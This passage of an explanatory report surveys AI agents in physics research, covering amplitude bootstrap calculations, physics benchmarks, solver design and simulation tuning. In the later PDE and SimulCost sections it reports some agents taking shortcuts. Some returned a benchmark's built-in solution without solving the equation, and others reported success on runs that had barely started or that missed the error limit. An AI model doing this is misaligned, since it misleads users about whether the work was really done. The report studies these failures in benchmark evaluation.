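A much smaller problem works the same way. Suppose an unknown function is a polynomial of degree three at most, f(x) = a + bx + cx² + dx³. If f(x) = f(1 − x), then d = 0 and c = −b. If f(0) = 0 as well, then a = 0, which leaves f(x) = bx(1 − x). If the slope at x = 0 is 2, then b = 2 and f(x) = 2x(1 − x). These conditions determine the function without a direct calculation, and any further known fact, such as f(1/2) = 1/2, can be used to test the result.

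Physicists encode each candidate function for the six-particle amplitude as a collection of "words" in a nine-letter alphabet, where each letter stands for a simple expression in the particles' momenta. Each word has two letters per loop, so at nine loops there are 9¹⁸, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷, possible words. Rules about which letters may come first or stand next to each other eliminate nearly all of them. *Six-Gluon Amplitudes in Planar N=4 Super-Yang-Mills Theory at Six and Seven Loops* (2019) used such rules to construct a small space of functions, then identified the amplitude from its symmetries and its predicted behaviour in special limits, such as when two particles travel in nearly the same direction and the amplitude must reduce to a simpler one.

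### One prompt and two routes

Two physicists at Anthropic took up the challenge in August. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xin Zhiyuan) describes their work in detail in *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026). The physicists used Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available model, in Claude Science, a harness for researchers. Their prompt stated the problem in one sentence. They added that they were going to sleep, and asked Claude to continue until told to stop and to report its progress every four to six hours.

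Claude calculated the amplitude in two ways. The first was the direct bootstrap, for which it wrote programs in Python with SymPy, a free algebra package.

The second went through a simpler quantity called a form factor, which describes how a particular disturbance produces three particles. *An eight loop amplitude*, the paper behind the 2023 record, had taken this route using antipodal duality, a surprising relationship between the form factor and the amplitude. Roughly, reading the form factor's words backwards and exchanging the letters by a fixed rule gives the amplitude's words. This works only for a two-dimensional slice of the possible momenta, so extending the result to all three dimensions requires further conditions.

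At nine loops, the form factor initially had 1.85 million unknown coefficients, and the equations were too large to fit in the computer's memory. Claude guessed part of the answer from the duality and removed more unknowns using symmetry, which left 76,000. The remaining equations had a single solution. Claude solved them using only whole numbers, which avoided rounding errors, and it could repeat the calculation with different large primes as a check. On one slice, the final amplitude has more than 30 billion terms, compared with 1.67 billion at eight loops.

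The two routes agreed on all 100,000-plus nonzero coefficients, according to *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily. The direct route doesn't need antipodal duality, a pattern physicists had found but had no general proof of, so the agreement also supports the duality.

Each route cost between $1,000 and $2,000 at ordinary prices, mostly for the language model. The Python programs for the direct bootstrap ran on 96 processors for about a week but added only about $100.

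### Dixon's check and the financial ties

Anthropic sent the result to Dixon on 1 September, and he confirmed that it was correct after two weeks of checking. 第一财经's *从物理难题到哥德巴赫猜想，头部AI公司加速挺进科学研究前沿* (2026) reports that he had considered a direct nine-loop calculation too hard and was surprised that Claude had managed it. His own group had been working towards nine loops since 2023. He compares the calculation to building a house of cards, because one wrong sign ruins the whole result.

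Dixon also points out that Claude relied on methods that he and his collaborators had developed over many years. It delivered the answer in their file format. He considers carrying out such a complicated recipe a great success but says the real breakthrough will come when AI proposes new physical principles.

Anthropic paid von Hippel for the guest post that announced the result. He disclosed the payment in the post and discussed it further in 4 gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (2026). He asked for the money because he is a freelance writer, and set a rate in the middle of the range he would have earned for journalism. He signed no confidentiality agreement and allowed only light edits. He hasn't seen the run's logs, but had no particular reason to doubt the company's account. He notes that other scientists can try similar problems with the same public model and would soon expose an exaggeration.

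The payment matters more for the claim that Claude needed almost no help than for the amplitude itself. That claim rests on Anthropic's description of what its employees did, whereas the amplitude is in a public archive, so any specialist can test it, as Dixon has done. Anthropic also chose this problem from the several that von Hippel had suggested, and companies are more likely to announce successes than failures.

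A group led by He Song at the Chinese Academy of Sciences independently reached most of the same result. On 17 September, eight days before Anthropic's announcement, the group published the core data for the amplitude from two to nine loops. According to 新智元, the physicists designed the approach and GPT-6 helped them calculate some of the constraints. Their success suggests that nine loops was more attainable than von Hippel had believed.

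### Why the nine-loop problem suited an agent

The two projects used different models on different problems. Claude Opus 4.5 did Schwartz's calculation in December 2025, and Fable 5.1 did the nine-loop calculation eight months later. Some of the improvement surely came from the better model, but we don't know how much because nobody has published a run of Fable 5.1 on Schwartz's problem.

But mistakes are also far easier to detect in the nine-loop problem. The amplitude must satisfy many exact conditions, usually more than are needed to determine the unknown coefficients. A wrong sign in one equation will generally contradict the others and leave no solution. Because the coefficients are exact, any discrepancy is an error, and an agent can't hide it by adjusting a parameter slightly. A new program can also be tested against the published answers for up to eight loops before it attempts the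 ninth.

Schwartz's calculation had few of these safeguards, so a wrong result could look right. The factorization formula was new, so there was no published version to compare it with. A wrong jet function still gave a smooth curve of about the right shape. The comparison with a simulation involved random scatter, and the uncertainty band depended on which scales were varied and by how much. Some conditions could expose the errors, such as the cancellation of μ, but Schwartz had to supply them, whereas the method used for the nine-loop problem already included such conditions.

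Agents have since been credited with further results in theoretical physics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, solved two open problems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026) reports that Anthropic credits Fable 5.2 with a new calculation about a theoretical phase transition connected with black holes, but that the preprint of 7 November names only an internal Claude research model, without a version. This makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the calculation with the same model or judge how quickly the models are improving.

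### PRL-Bench and PhysMaster

PRL-Bench is meant to measure how often agents fail, which individual successes don't show. It has 100 tasks adapted from papers in *Physical Review Letters*, and experts estimated that each would take a specialised PhD student more than six hours. Miao, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark in *Advancing and Evaluating AI Agents for Frontier Physics Research*, along with PhysMaster, a harness they built for such tasks. The scores below are for models from the first half of 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

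Each task has several parts. In one task, about electrons in stacked sheets of graphene, the agent must first prove from a symmetry that every energy level occurs exactly twice. It then builds a 242 × 242 matrix, computes the energies and checks the program against the proof by confirming that the paired levels differ by less than 10⁻¹⁰. Further parts use the same model to calculate other properties.

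A grader decides whether the answer satisfies each item on a list, with no partial credit, and the results are converted to a score out of 100. The agents had no web access. Miao and colleagues compared PhysMaster with a simple harness called ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. They averaged three runs for each combination:

| Model | ReAct | PhysMaster |
|---|---|---|
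| GPT-5.4 | 44.8 | 51.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.1 | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.7 | 47.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.3 | 42.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 18.9 | 36.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 23.4 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.3 | 33.5 |

PhysMaster's main idea is to avoid depending on a single line of attack. It keeps several complete candidate solutions, and a "critic" agent scores each one. The harness then decides which candidate to work on next by calculating

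average score + C √(ln(N + 1)/n)

where n is how often it has worked on that candidate, N is how often it has worked on the candidate's parent in the tree of attempts, and C sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose C is 1 and N is 9. A candidate with an average score of 0.7 after eight visits gets 1.24, while one with a score of 0.5 after a single visit gets 2.02, so the harness returns to the neglected one. This gives the agent a way out when its favourite approach rests on an early mistake. PhysMaster also condenses its detailed records into short summaries of what worked and what failed, which other branches can use.

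PhysMaster's advantage over other harnesses is much smaller than the table might suggest. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI's general-purpose Codex scored 48.6, 2.5 points below PhysMaster, and did better than PhysMaster on condensed matter physics. OpenClaw, another general harness, scored 46.2 at under a quarter of PhysMaster's cost per task and did best on particle physics.

Miao and colleagues sorted the failures into three types. In coverage errors, the agent leaves out part of the answer. In analytical errors, it makes a mistake in derivation or calculation, and in conceptual errors, it uses the wrong physics. Schwartz encountered all three, in the skipped tasks, the incorrect soft radiation and the factorization formula from another system. PhysMaster mostly reduced coverage errors, which fell from 50.8% to 37.6% of GPT-5.4's failures. Analytical errors then made up a larger share, and conceptual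 errors changed little. A harness can apparently help an agent finish its work more easily than it can supply missing knowledge of physics.

The scores are approximate because GPT-5.4 graded the answers, including its own. The lists of required items can also contain mistakes. In the graphene task, one item gives an angle as 2π, although the task's definitions make it 0. This error is harmless because both angles have a cosine of 1. Even with a perfect grader, the score would not be comparable with the 49 out of 50 on TheoPhysEval, where a newer model needed to get only the final answers right.

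### What physics-intern adds

Hugging Face tested its nine-agent harness, *physics-intern*, on CritPt. The harness raised the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 17.7% to 31.4%, Gemini 3 Flash from 8.6% to 15.7%, and Kimi K2.6 from 8.0% to 21.4%. In May 2026, 31.4% was slightly above the best published score. However, CritPt's official scores are far too low, so the harness's true effect is uncertain.

Much of Kimi's gain came from dividing the work into many shorter calls, which kept the model from reaching its output limit, and had little to do with better physics. In a separate run without the harness, the model reached that limit on 56 of the 70 problems before giving an answer.

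One problem shows more clearly what the reviewers contribute. The task is to find how reliably a small quantum computation survives noise when a check catches some of the errors. On its own, Gemini 3 Flash solved it in two of 40 attempts. Most of its answers were that the computation always survives, which can't be true of a noisy device. With *physics-intern*, it succeeded in all 20 attempts. Hugging Face also tried generating many answers and repeatedly combining the best ones, which cost about 20 times as much as a single attempt but worked only 35% of the time. When most of the answers contained the same mistake, combining them preserved it. A simpler harness, in which one manager wrote instructions for temporary helpers, succeeded 85% of the time.

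With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the full benchmark, the agents that checked results produced about as much of the output (37%) as those that did the calculations (36%). The senior critic raised 234 objections, about 15% of them against results the team had already accepted. The adjudicator upheld 60% of the objections to accepted results, so roughly 20 of these results lost their accepted status.

The critic could be wrong as well. In one run on the quantum problem, it objected to a correct formula because it miscalculated the probability at a certain noise level as 6.78. The adjudicator redid the substitution and got the correct value, 0.25. Without that second calculation, the review would have rejected a correct answer.

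In early trials, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 seemed to benefit less from the harness than the Gemini models. The GPT models started from higher scores but still sometimes settled too quickly on a plausible wrong answer. The CritPt problems are also much shorter than a research project. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, *physics-intern* used about 600,000 tokens per problem on average, a sixtieth of what Schwartz's calculation took.

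## Choosing a numerical method and writing a new solver

Unlike an exact result such as the nine-loop amplitude, a solver's output satisfies its equations only approximately. There are usually several ways to approximate the equations, some much better than others. An agent that writes a new solver has to decide how to step through time, how to represent the solution in space, and how to treat shocks and boundaries. Each choice should depend on some feature of the equations.

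### Stiffness and time steps

A system is stiff when it contains processes on very different time scales, such as a chemical reaction that takes milliseconds in a reactor that takes an hour to warm up. *Modeling of Molecular Communication Channels* (2026) gives the usual rule of using implicit methods for stiff systems and explicit methods for the rest.

The equation y′ = −1000y shows why. Its solution decays to almost nothing within 10 milliseconds. Explicit Euler, the simplest explicit method, assumes that the present slope lasts for the whole step h:

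new y = y + h(−1000y) = (1 − 1000h) y

For y to shrink, the factor 1 − 1000h must lie between −1 and 1, so h must be below 0.002. With h = 0.003 the factor is −2, and after ten steps y is 1,024 times its starting value. Implicit Euler uses the slope at the end of the step instead:

new y = y − 1000h (new y), so new y = y / (1 + 1000h)

The divisor is greater than 1 for every positive h, so y shrinks at any step size. As with the rod, a stable answer can still be inaccurate. A single step of 0.01 leaves 9% of the starting value, while the exact solution leaves 0.005%.

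A more accurate explicit method hardly raises the limit on the step size. For the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) gives a maximum of 2.785 for the step multiplied by the decay rate, so the step here can be at most 0.0028.

Such small steps don't matter much if the solution vanishes in 10 milliseconds, but they add a lot of computing time if part of the solution changes slowly. Consider y′ = −1000(y − cos t), starting from y = 1. The solution follows cos t, which takes more than six seconds to repeat. Explicit Euler still needs steps below 0.002, so it takes more than 5,000 steps to cover ten seconds. Implicit Euler can use 100 steps of 0.1 and stay within 0.0001 of the exact solution. Each implicit step takes more computation, because a program with many unknowns must solve a large set of simultaneous equations.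 That extra work is wasted on a problem that isn't stiff.

A fine grid alone can make a problem stiff. On the 2 cm grid for the graphite rod, a pattern of alternating hot and cold points decays at a rate of 12.2 per second. This limits the time step to 2/12.2 = 0.164 seconds, even though the rod as a whole takes minutes to warm up.

### Grids, shocks and boundaries

The rod program used finite differences, which store the solution at grid points and work well for smooth solutions on simple shapes. Finite volumes store the solution's average in each cell and calculate the flow through each face. Whatever leaves one cell enters the next, so the total is conserved. Spectral methods write the solution as a sum of smooth functions, such as sine waves, that each span the whole domain.

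Shocks are a good reason to choose finite volumes. In Burgers' equation, ∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = 0, fast fluid catches up with slow fluid and forms a jump. If u is 1 on the left of the jump and 0 on the right, the jump should move right at speed 1/2. A simple finite-difference program might use

new uᵢ = uᵢ − (Δt/Δx) uᵢ (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)

To the right of the jump uᵢ is 0, and to the left uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁ is 0, so nothing ever changes. The shock stands still on every grid, however fine. The finite-volume version is

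new uᵢ = uᵢ − (Δt/Δx) (uᵢ²/2 − uᵢ₋₁²/2)

Now the first cell to the right of the jump gains Δt/(2Δx) in the first step, and the shock moves at the correct speed. The two formulas give nearly the same answer on smooth solutions, so a smooth test problem wouldn't reveal the difference.

Spectral methods are extremely accurate for smooth solutions. But at a jump, a sum of sine waves overshoots by about 9% of the jump's height, an error called the Gibbs phenomenon. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but no lower. Sine waves also repeat, so they suit periodic boundaries, where whatever leaves on one side comes back on the other. A fixed temperature at one end requires other functions, such as Chebyshev polynomials. For complicated shapes, engineers often use finite elements, which divide the domain into small pieces such as triangles and fit a simple polynomial on each.

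Refining the grid is often a poor substitute for a better method. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPDE*, simulated one full turn of a notched disk, which should end up exactly as it started. A simple first-order method on a 96 × 96 grid had a relative error of 1.19. Refining the grid to 256 × 256 took about 18 times as long and reduced the error to 0.95. A fifth-order method designed for sharp edges had an error of 0.46 on the original grid.

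Finally, many solvers must solve a large linear system. Conjugate gradients, a popular method, finds the solution by moving downhill to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. But the Helmholtz equation for waves, −u″ − k²u = f, doesn't always give a bowl. On an interval of length 1 with u = 0 at both ends, the left side multiplies sin πx by π² − k² and sin 2πx by 4π² − k². For k = 5 these factors are about −15 and +14, so the surface curves down in one direction and up in another, and conjugate gradients can fail. The agent then needs a method that can handle both positive and negative factors, such as MINRES.

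### How well agents choose

AutoPDE is an agent that must write down the type of equation and a suitable method before it writes code, and it can consult written guides to ten families of equations. It solved 54.5% of 191 problems with either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.1 as the model, while the best of the other agents solved 40.3%. Most of AutoPDE's success came from the guides. On a harder subset of 107 problems, removing the guides and the written choice of method cut its success rate from 48.6% to 14.0%. Dong and colleagues therefore did much of the work of choosing methods when they wrote the guides.

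The agents without guides often chose the right technique but couldn't make it work. When a flow carries heat much faster than the heat spreads, finite element methods need an extra stabilising term. The agents running on Opus nearly always included one, but most of their solvers still failed because the term's strength didn't match the grid. Guides can be unnecessary for easier problems. Opus solved all 50 problems with the Poisson equation, one of the easiest cases, in a single attempt each without tools, while AutoPDE solved 42.

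Newer models seem to need less direction. Linghu and Wang (2026), in *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, gave GPT-5.5 a set of 128 problems with three different guides. One prescribed the method with code examples, one prescribed it in words, and one left it to the agent. The agent solved 80 problems with each of the first two guides and 77 with the third. These were standard equations, though. In a separate test of transport problems with free choice of method, all 16 programs failed because they used a first-order method that was too inaccurate for the coarse grid. All 16 passed on a finer grid.

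Some agents avoided choosing a numerical method. Benchmark designers often pick a solution first and then work out the forces and boundary values that produce it. An agent can recover that solution from the problem statement and return it without solving the equation. In their main experiment, which used GPT-5.2, Linghu and Wang found that 125 of the 1,162 passing programs did this. When the instructions forbade it, every passing program solved the equation numerically.

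An agent with access to a standard library hardly has to choose a method for stiff problems, because the routine LSODA switches between stiff and non-stiff methods automatically. Chen and Yin (2026), in *Training Numerical Intelligence via Auto-Diagnosis and Skill Discovery*, barred such routines and had agents write their own solvers. The solvers became more accurate and more robust after the agents diagnosed the weaknesses of their first versions and looked for remedies in the literature, but they were compared only with those first versions. *DGA2D* (2026) makes a more demanding comparison, testing solvers designed by language models against LSODA and two other strong library routines. Its own search produced the best overall result, but on only seven systems.

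Agents sometimes choose a solver for reasons unrelated to the equations. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026), agents replaced the linear solver MUMPS with UMFPACK to avoid installing MUMPS. They expected UMFPACK to perform about as well, and they documented the change.

### A solver for the afterglow of the Big Bang

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) described a much larger project. Mishra-Sharma, an Anthropic researcher, had Claude Opus 4.6 write a Boltzmann solver, a program that follows light, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter through the early universe to predict the statistical pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the faint afterglow of the Big Bang. Mishra-Sharma knows the subject in outline but couldn't have written the solver in a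 reasonable time.

Cosmologists already have two standard Boltzmann solvers, CLASS and CAMB. The new one was to be differentiable, meaning it would also calculate how its predictions change when the inputs change slightly. That makes it much faster to find the cosmological parameters that fit a set of observations. Mishra-Sharma asked for all the features of CLASS and agreement with it to 0.1%, about as closely as CLASS and CAMB agree.

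Mishra-Sharma and Claude first wrote a plan in a file that stayed in Claude's context. Claude then worked on a computing cluster, testing its code against CLASS as it went. It saved its progress in a public code repository, which Mishra-Sharma sometimes checked from a phone. Models can stop before a long task is finished, so the post recommends a "Ralph loop", which sends the agent back to work whenever it reports that it is done, for up to 20 rounds in the post's example. Claude didn't run continuously, and an earlier version of the post, Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), mentions several restarts.

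A second file recorded progress, including failed attempts and why they failed, so that a new session would not repeat them. In an example entry that Mishra-Sharma gives, the explicit integrator Tsit5 fails because the equations are too stiff, and the implicit integrator Kvaerno5 replaces it. Kvaerno5 belongs to the ESDIRK family, one of the three that *Differences Between Methods for Solving Stiff ODEs* (Rackauckas, 2024) lists as standard for stiff problems. The equations are stiff because, before atoms formed, photons scattered off electrons on time scales far shorter than that of the universe's expansion.

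After a few days, Claude's solver agreed with CLASS to better than 1% across its outputs, but it was well short of a finished tool because in some regimes the agreement wasn't good enough. For a while, Claude tested the code with only one set of cosmological parameters, so it could miss bugs that appeared only with others. It also confused gauge conventions and spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once. Such bugs are hard to trace because each stage of the calculation feeds the next, so a small error in modelling how the first atoms formed shifts everything calculated afterwards. For this reason, Mishra-Sharma preferred a single agent working through the stages in sequence over a large team working in parallel.

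Claude had some freedom in how to solve the equations, but the brief specified the features, the accuracy and the programming framework. It also had a working example in CLASS, which includes an implicit integrator for the stiff equations. CLASS is about as strong a standard of accuracy as any available. The case that the work saved labour would be stronger with a comparison to other differentiable solvers. Zhou, Giovanetti and Liu (2026) published one of these, *ABCMB*, a month earlier, and it also agrees with CLASS to better than 1%. Mishra-Sharma also reports no test of the derivatives, although they were the reason for writing a new solver.

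### WorldSolver

*WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents write physics simulations without a reference program to work from. Its 168 tasks, such as simulating a cube falling into water or a scarf sliding down a slope, are based on 61 computer graphics papers. The agent receives a description, the shapes and physical parameters, and the code that draws the result, and it must write the code that computes the motion. It can use general mathematical libraries, but not existing physics engines or the internet.

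A program that fails to run gets zero. Otherwise its score is the average of an appearance score and a physics score. For appearance, GPT-5.6 Sol looks at 20 frames of the video and judges whether the expected events happen. For physics, a separate program checks three to five rules that the agents don't see, such as that momentum is conserved or that solid objects don't pass through each other.

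| Model | Overall | Fluids | Rigid bodies | Cloth and shells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.7 | 49.6 | 54.8 | 35.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.7 | 48.1 | 44.4 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.3 | 35.8 | 38.9 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24.6 | 19.9 | 31.1 | 30.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.6 | 16.9 | 30.7 | 27.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 22.7 | 19.8 | 32.0 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 17.1 | 9.7 | 34.0 | 12.8 |

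Much of the difference between models comes from how often their solvers ran. GPT-5.6 Sol's solvers produced valid output in 82% of tasks and Kimi's in 38%. Among the solvers that ran, the averages were about 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 45 for Kimi.

Many simulations looked right but broke the laws of physics. GPT-5.6 Sol's simulation of a chain of colliding billiard balls scored 99.5 for appearance, but the total momentum changed in a way that didn't match the recorded forces. In Qwen's cloth simulation, the cloth draped convincingly but passed through the obstacles beneath it.

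The opposite also happened in GPT-5.6 Sol's simulation of a wind turbine. The rotor barely turned, yet the solver got a perfect physics score because forces and momentum balance easily when both are close to zero. A motionless scene with 100 for physics and 0 for appearance would average 50, higher than either leading agent's overall score.

The agents chose the methods here, but they had little chance to improve on their first choice. They had 30 minutes per task. Jiang and colleagues also instructed them to save a complete version early and make at most two rounds of corrections, because agents otherwise tended to keep designing and might submit nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol used about nine minutes on average. An agent that could run its solver, study the video and revise for a day might do much better.

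Jiang and colleagues also don't report baseline scores for the solvers in the original papers or for a human programmer, so nobody knows what a good solver would get. The scores are useful for comparing agents, but they don't show how close the best agent, at 48.7, is to expert work.

### ATHENA

In *ATHENA*, Toscano, Chen and Karniadakis (2025) designed a team of agents that searches for a suitable method over repeated attempts. A strategist proposes a method, a critic looks for flaws in it, and other agents adapt existing code templates and run the program. An advisor then studies the plots and awards up to 100 points: 35 for running properly, 35 for accuracy, and 15 each for fine details and efficiency. The advisor's diagnosis guides the next attempt.

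One test was a two-dimensional version of Burgers' equation. When asked directly, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a spectral method, the wrong kind for a shock. They then filtered the resulting ripples so heavily that the wave stopped moving. Gemini 3.0's solution moved but became unstable at the shock.

ATHENA, which runs on the same models, noticed that the starting state depended only on s = x + y. The equation then becomes

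∂u/∂t + 2u ∂u/∂s = 0

so each value of u travels along s at a constant speed of 2u. A value that starts at s₀ is found at s = s₀ + 2u₀(s₀)t, where u₀ is the starting state. The program solves this for s₀ and needs no grid at all. By itself, the formula gives a unique answer only until faster values overtake slower ones and a shock forms.

The comparison doesn't show why ATHENA did better. ATHENA had expert instructions, code templates and repeated attempts, while the other models had a direct prompt. A general coding agent with the same templates would have been a stronger baseline. ATHENA was also less free to choose a method than "search" suggests, because its instructions require it to classify the equation first and then recommend, for example, spectral methods for smooth solutions and discontinuous Galerkin methods, which tolerate jumps, for equations that form shocks. The trick with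 s = x + y is better evidence of independent choice, since it depended on the particular starting state.

On other problems, ATHENA trained neural networks to satisfy an equation, and the baselines were stronger. For Burgers' equation with viscosity, its network had a relative error of 5.3 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for the best human-designed network. For the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how materials separate into phases, its error was only about 9% lower than that of a network from an earlier paper by Toscano and others, and ATHENA's instructions included that paper's training technique. The comparison leaves out conventional solvers, which routinely reach such accuracy on smooth one-dimensional problems.

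A person still found the best method for the hardest of these problems, a Burgers equation without viscosity. ATHENA had ruled out every option except sine waves because the boundaries were periodic, but the sine waves rippled at the shock. A user suggested periodic wavelets, short waves that can concentrate around the shock. ATHENA wrote the code, got an error of 16.8% and concluded that the idea had failed. The user kept the wavelets but changed the training schedule, and the error fell to 0.03%. ATHENA's best attempt alone had an error of 0.14%, so the improvement was about a factor of four, though Toscano and colleagues call it an order of magnitude.

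The same group later acknowledged that ATHENA's expert knowledge was mostly in its prompts, templates and run histories. *GRAFT-ATHENA* (Toscano, Chai and Karniadakis, 2026) replaced much of this with a tree of possible choices and a record of how each method had performed. For a new problem, the system looks up similar ones and favours the methods that worked on them. It can also add methods to the tree by reading the manuals of established simulation programs, which it then runs instead of writing its own solver.

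## Setting up and tuning simulations in existing software

Physicists and engineers rarely write a new solver when a good one already exists. For flows of air and water, many use OpenFOAM, a free collection of finite-volume solvers. OpenFOAM discretises the equations, but an agent using it still has to turn a request into a "case", a folder of text files that specify what the solver should compute.

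To simulate the airflow past a wing tilted at 10 degrees, an agent has to describe the wing and the region of air around it, then divide that region into a mesh of cells. The cells need to be small near the wing's surface, where the air's speed changes sharply. The agent sets boundary conditions for the inlet, the outlet and the wing. It decides whether to treat the air as compressible and picks a turbulence model, a set of approximate equations for eddies too small for the mesh. It also chooses the time step and the tolerances at which the iterative parts of the calculation stop.

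Many of these choices depend on each other. *PhyNiKCE* (Fan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an inlet with a fixed total pressure, which needs only a relative pressure in an incompressible flow but an absolute pressure and thermodynamic coefficients in a compressible one. OpenFOAM comes with about 400 tutorial cases that an agent can copy, but they don't cover every combination of solver and turbulence model.

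### What a finer grid costs

A cubic grid with 100 cells along each edge has a million cells. Halving the spacing gives eight million. In an explicit solver for a moving fluid, the time step has to shrink too, because the calculation becomes unstable if the flow crosses more than about one cell per step:

Δt = C Δx / v

Here v is the highest speed at which anything travels through the fluid, and C, the Courant number, is usually below 1. Halving Δx therefore doubles the number of time steps, and in three dimensions the total computing time rises by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. A one-hour run becomes 16 hours, and halving the spacing again makes it nearly 11 days. For explicit heat-flow solvers like the one for the graphite rod, the time step shrinks in proportion to Δx², so the factor is 32.

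Accuracy improves much less than the amount of computation grows. If the error shrinks with Δx², as it did for the rod, reducing it by a factor of 100 takes a grid ten times finer and 10,000 times as much computation. Tuning therefore means finding the coarsest settings that are still accurate enough.

### SimulCost: guessing against scanning

*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models make this trade-off, using 11 simulators of fluids, heat, solids and plasmas. The paper reports a twelfth separately because its computation could be measured only in seconds, not in operations. In each task, a model sets one parameter, such as the number of cells or the time step, while the others stay at reasonable values. The model gets one guess in 2,643 tasks and up to ten trials in 2,304. After each trial, it receives the total computation used so far and how much the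 result changes at a finer setting.

A model succeeds if its output is close enough to that of a reference run. For a gas flow with a shock, for example, the permitted error is 8%, 2% or 1%, depending on the accuracy level. The reference usually comes from an ordinary scan, which starts with a coarse value and repeatedly refines it by a fixed factor until two successive runs agree within the limit.

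| Model | Success, one guess | Cost (cheapest adequate run = 1) | Success, up to ten trials | Cost (whole scan = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 2.6 | 80.8% | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.7% | 2.6 | 66.1% | 2.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.5% | 2.3 | 77.1% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.3% | 2.6 | 67.7% | 1.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 44.8% | 5.0 | 70.6% | 2.3 |

The costs are averages over successful tasks. At the highest accuracy level, 39% of the models' single guesses and 71% of their series of trials succeeded.

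A scan is a loop of a few lines, yet it used less compute than any model's trial and error. The success rates are harder to compare, because Cao and colleagues kept only tasks that the scan had solved. The models also couldn't write programs, whereas an agent in an ordinary harness could write the scan itself. Cao and colleagues recommend that models call a scan instead of relying on their own judgement. When a model supplied only the starting value for a scan, the success rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, but compute use rose too because the starting values were often needlessly fine. In one task, the model started with a Courant number of 0.1 where 0.5 would have been enough, and the run used 13.8 times as much compute as necessary.

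In one failed task, a model gave a heat-flow solver such a loose tolerance that it stopped after a single iteration. The convergence check repeated the run with a tolerance ten times tighter, and that run also stopped after one iteration. The two results were identical, so the model reported success, although the solver had barely started. An unchanged result is evidence of accuracy only if changing the setting made the program do something different.

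In another task, a grid spacing of 0.025 gave an error of 0.000307, just above the limit of 0.0003. The model tried 0.024, 0.023, 0.0245 and 0.0248, then incorrectly reported that 0.000307 met the limit. The runs at 0.0245 and 0.0248 used exactly the same amount of computation and number of iterations as the run at 0.025, so the program had probably rounded all three spacings to the same grid. The scan had selected a grid spacing of 0.01.

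A third log is from a simulation of two-dimensional flow around obstacles. The model's first grid, with a resolution of 20, passed the test, but the model kept doubling the resolution up to 640, by which point it had used 15,000 times as much computation as the first run. The last doubling multiplied the computation per run by 8.1, close to the factor of 8 expected in two dimensions. Cao and colleagues correctly count the continued refinement as a misunderstanding of the instructions. But the task's limit was very loose, and the differences between successive resolutions were 35%, 21%, 14%, 19% and 26%. A physicist who saw the differences start to grow again would not have trusted the first grid either.

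Examples of earlier runs helped when the model had a single guess but hurt when it could run a series of trials. On five of the simulators, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate with single guesses rose from 47% without examples to 75% with examples from all three accuracy levels, while its success rate with series of trials fell from 64% to 46%. The examples improved its first guess, but it then stayed too close to the values it had seen.

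Higher reasoning effort did not consistently improve GPT-5's results. At the highest accuracy level, high effort gave better single guesses than minimal effort (59% against 48%) but worse results over several trials (76% against 85%). The models often used familiar defaults. For example, Llama set the parameter that controls how sharply a solver resolves shocks to 1.5 in all 134 tasks, although the reference value was 1.0 in 87% of them. Cao and colleagues tested only five models, all from 2025 or earlier.

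### Getting an OpenFOAM case to run

*A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) tested OpenCode, a general coding harness, on the computational fluid dynamics (CFD) software OpenFOAM. Nine of the test cases were close to existing tutorials. With the model MiniMax-M2.1 and OpenCode's usual instructions, four of the nine ran to the end. Xiao and colleagues then told the agent to copy the most similar tutorial, change as little as possible and use the error log for repairs. With these instructions, all nine ran to the end, and seven came close to the reference flow.

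OpenFOAM's error messages help a great deal with this kind of work. One run crashed because the agent had specified a gas mixture type that the installed version didn't support. The log showed the faulty entry and the permitted alternative, so fixing it required changing only one word.

Building meshes was harder. In four two-dimensional cases, the agent had to mesh the region around an obstacle such as a cylinder. Two of MiniMax's meshes left the obstacle out, and a third kept it at the tutorial's position instead of the requested one. A missing obstacle may not trigger an error message, because a solver can also compute the flow through an empty channel. GPT-5.2 built usable meshes and completed all four cases. However, Xiao and colleagues describe the resulting flows only as reasonable and physically plausible, without comparing them with a reference. They also ran each case just once,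 and a single obstacle in a flat channel is much simpler to mesh than a car in three dimensions.

### A finished run and a correct flow

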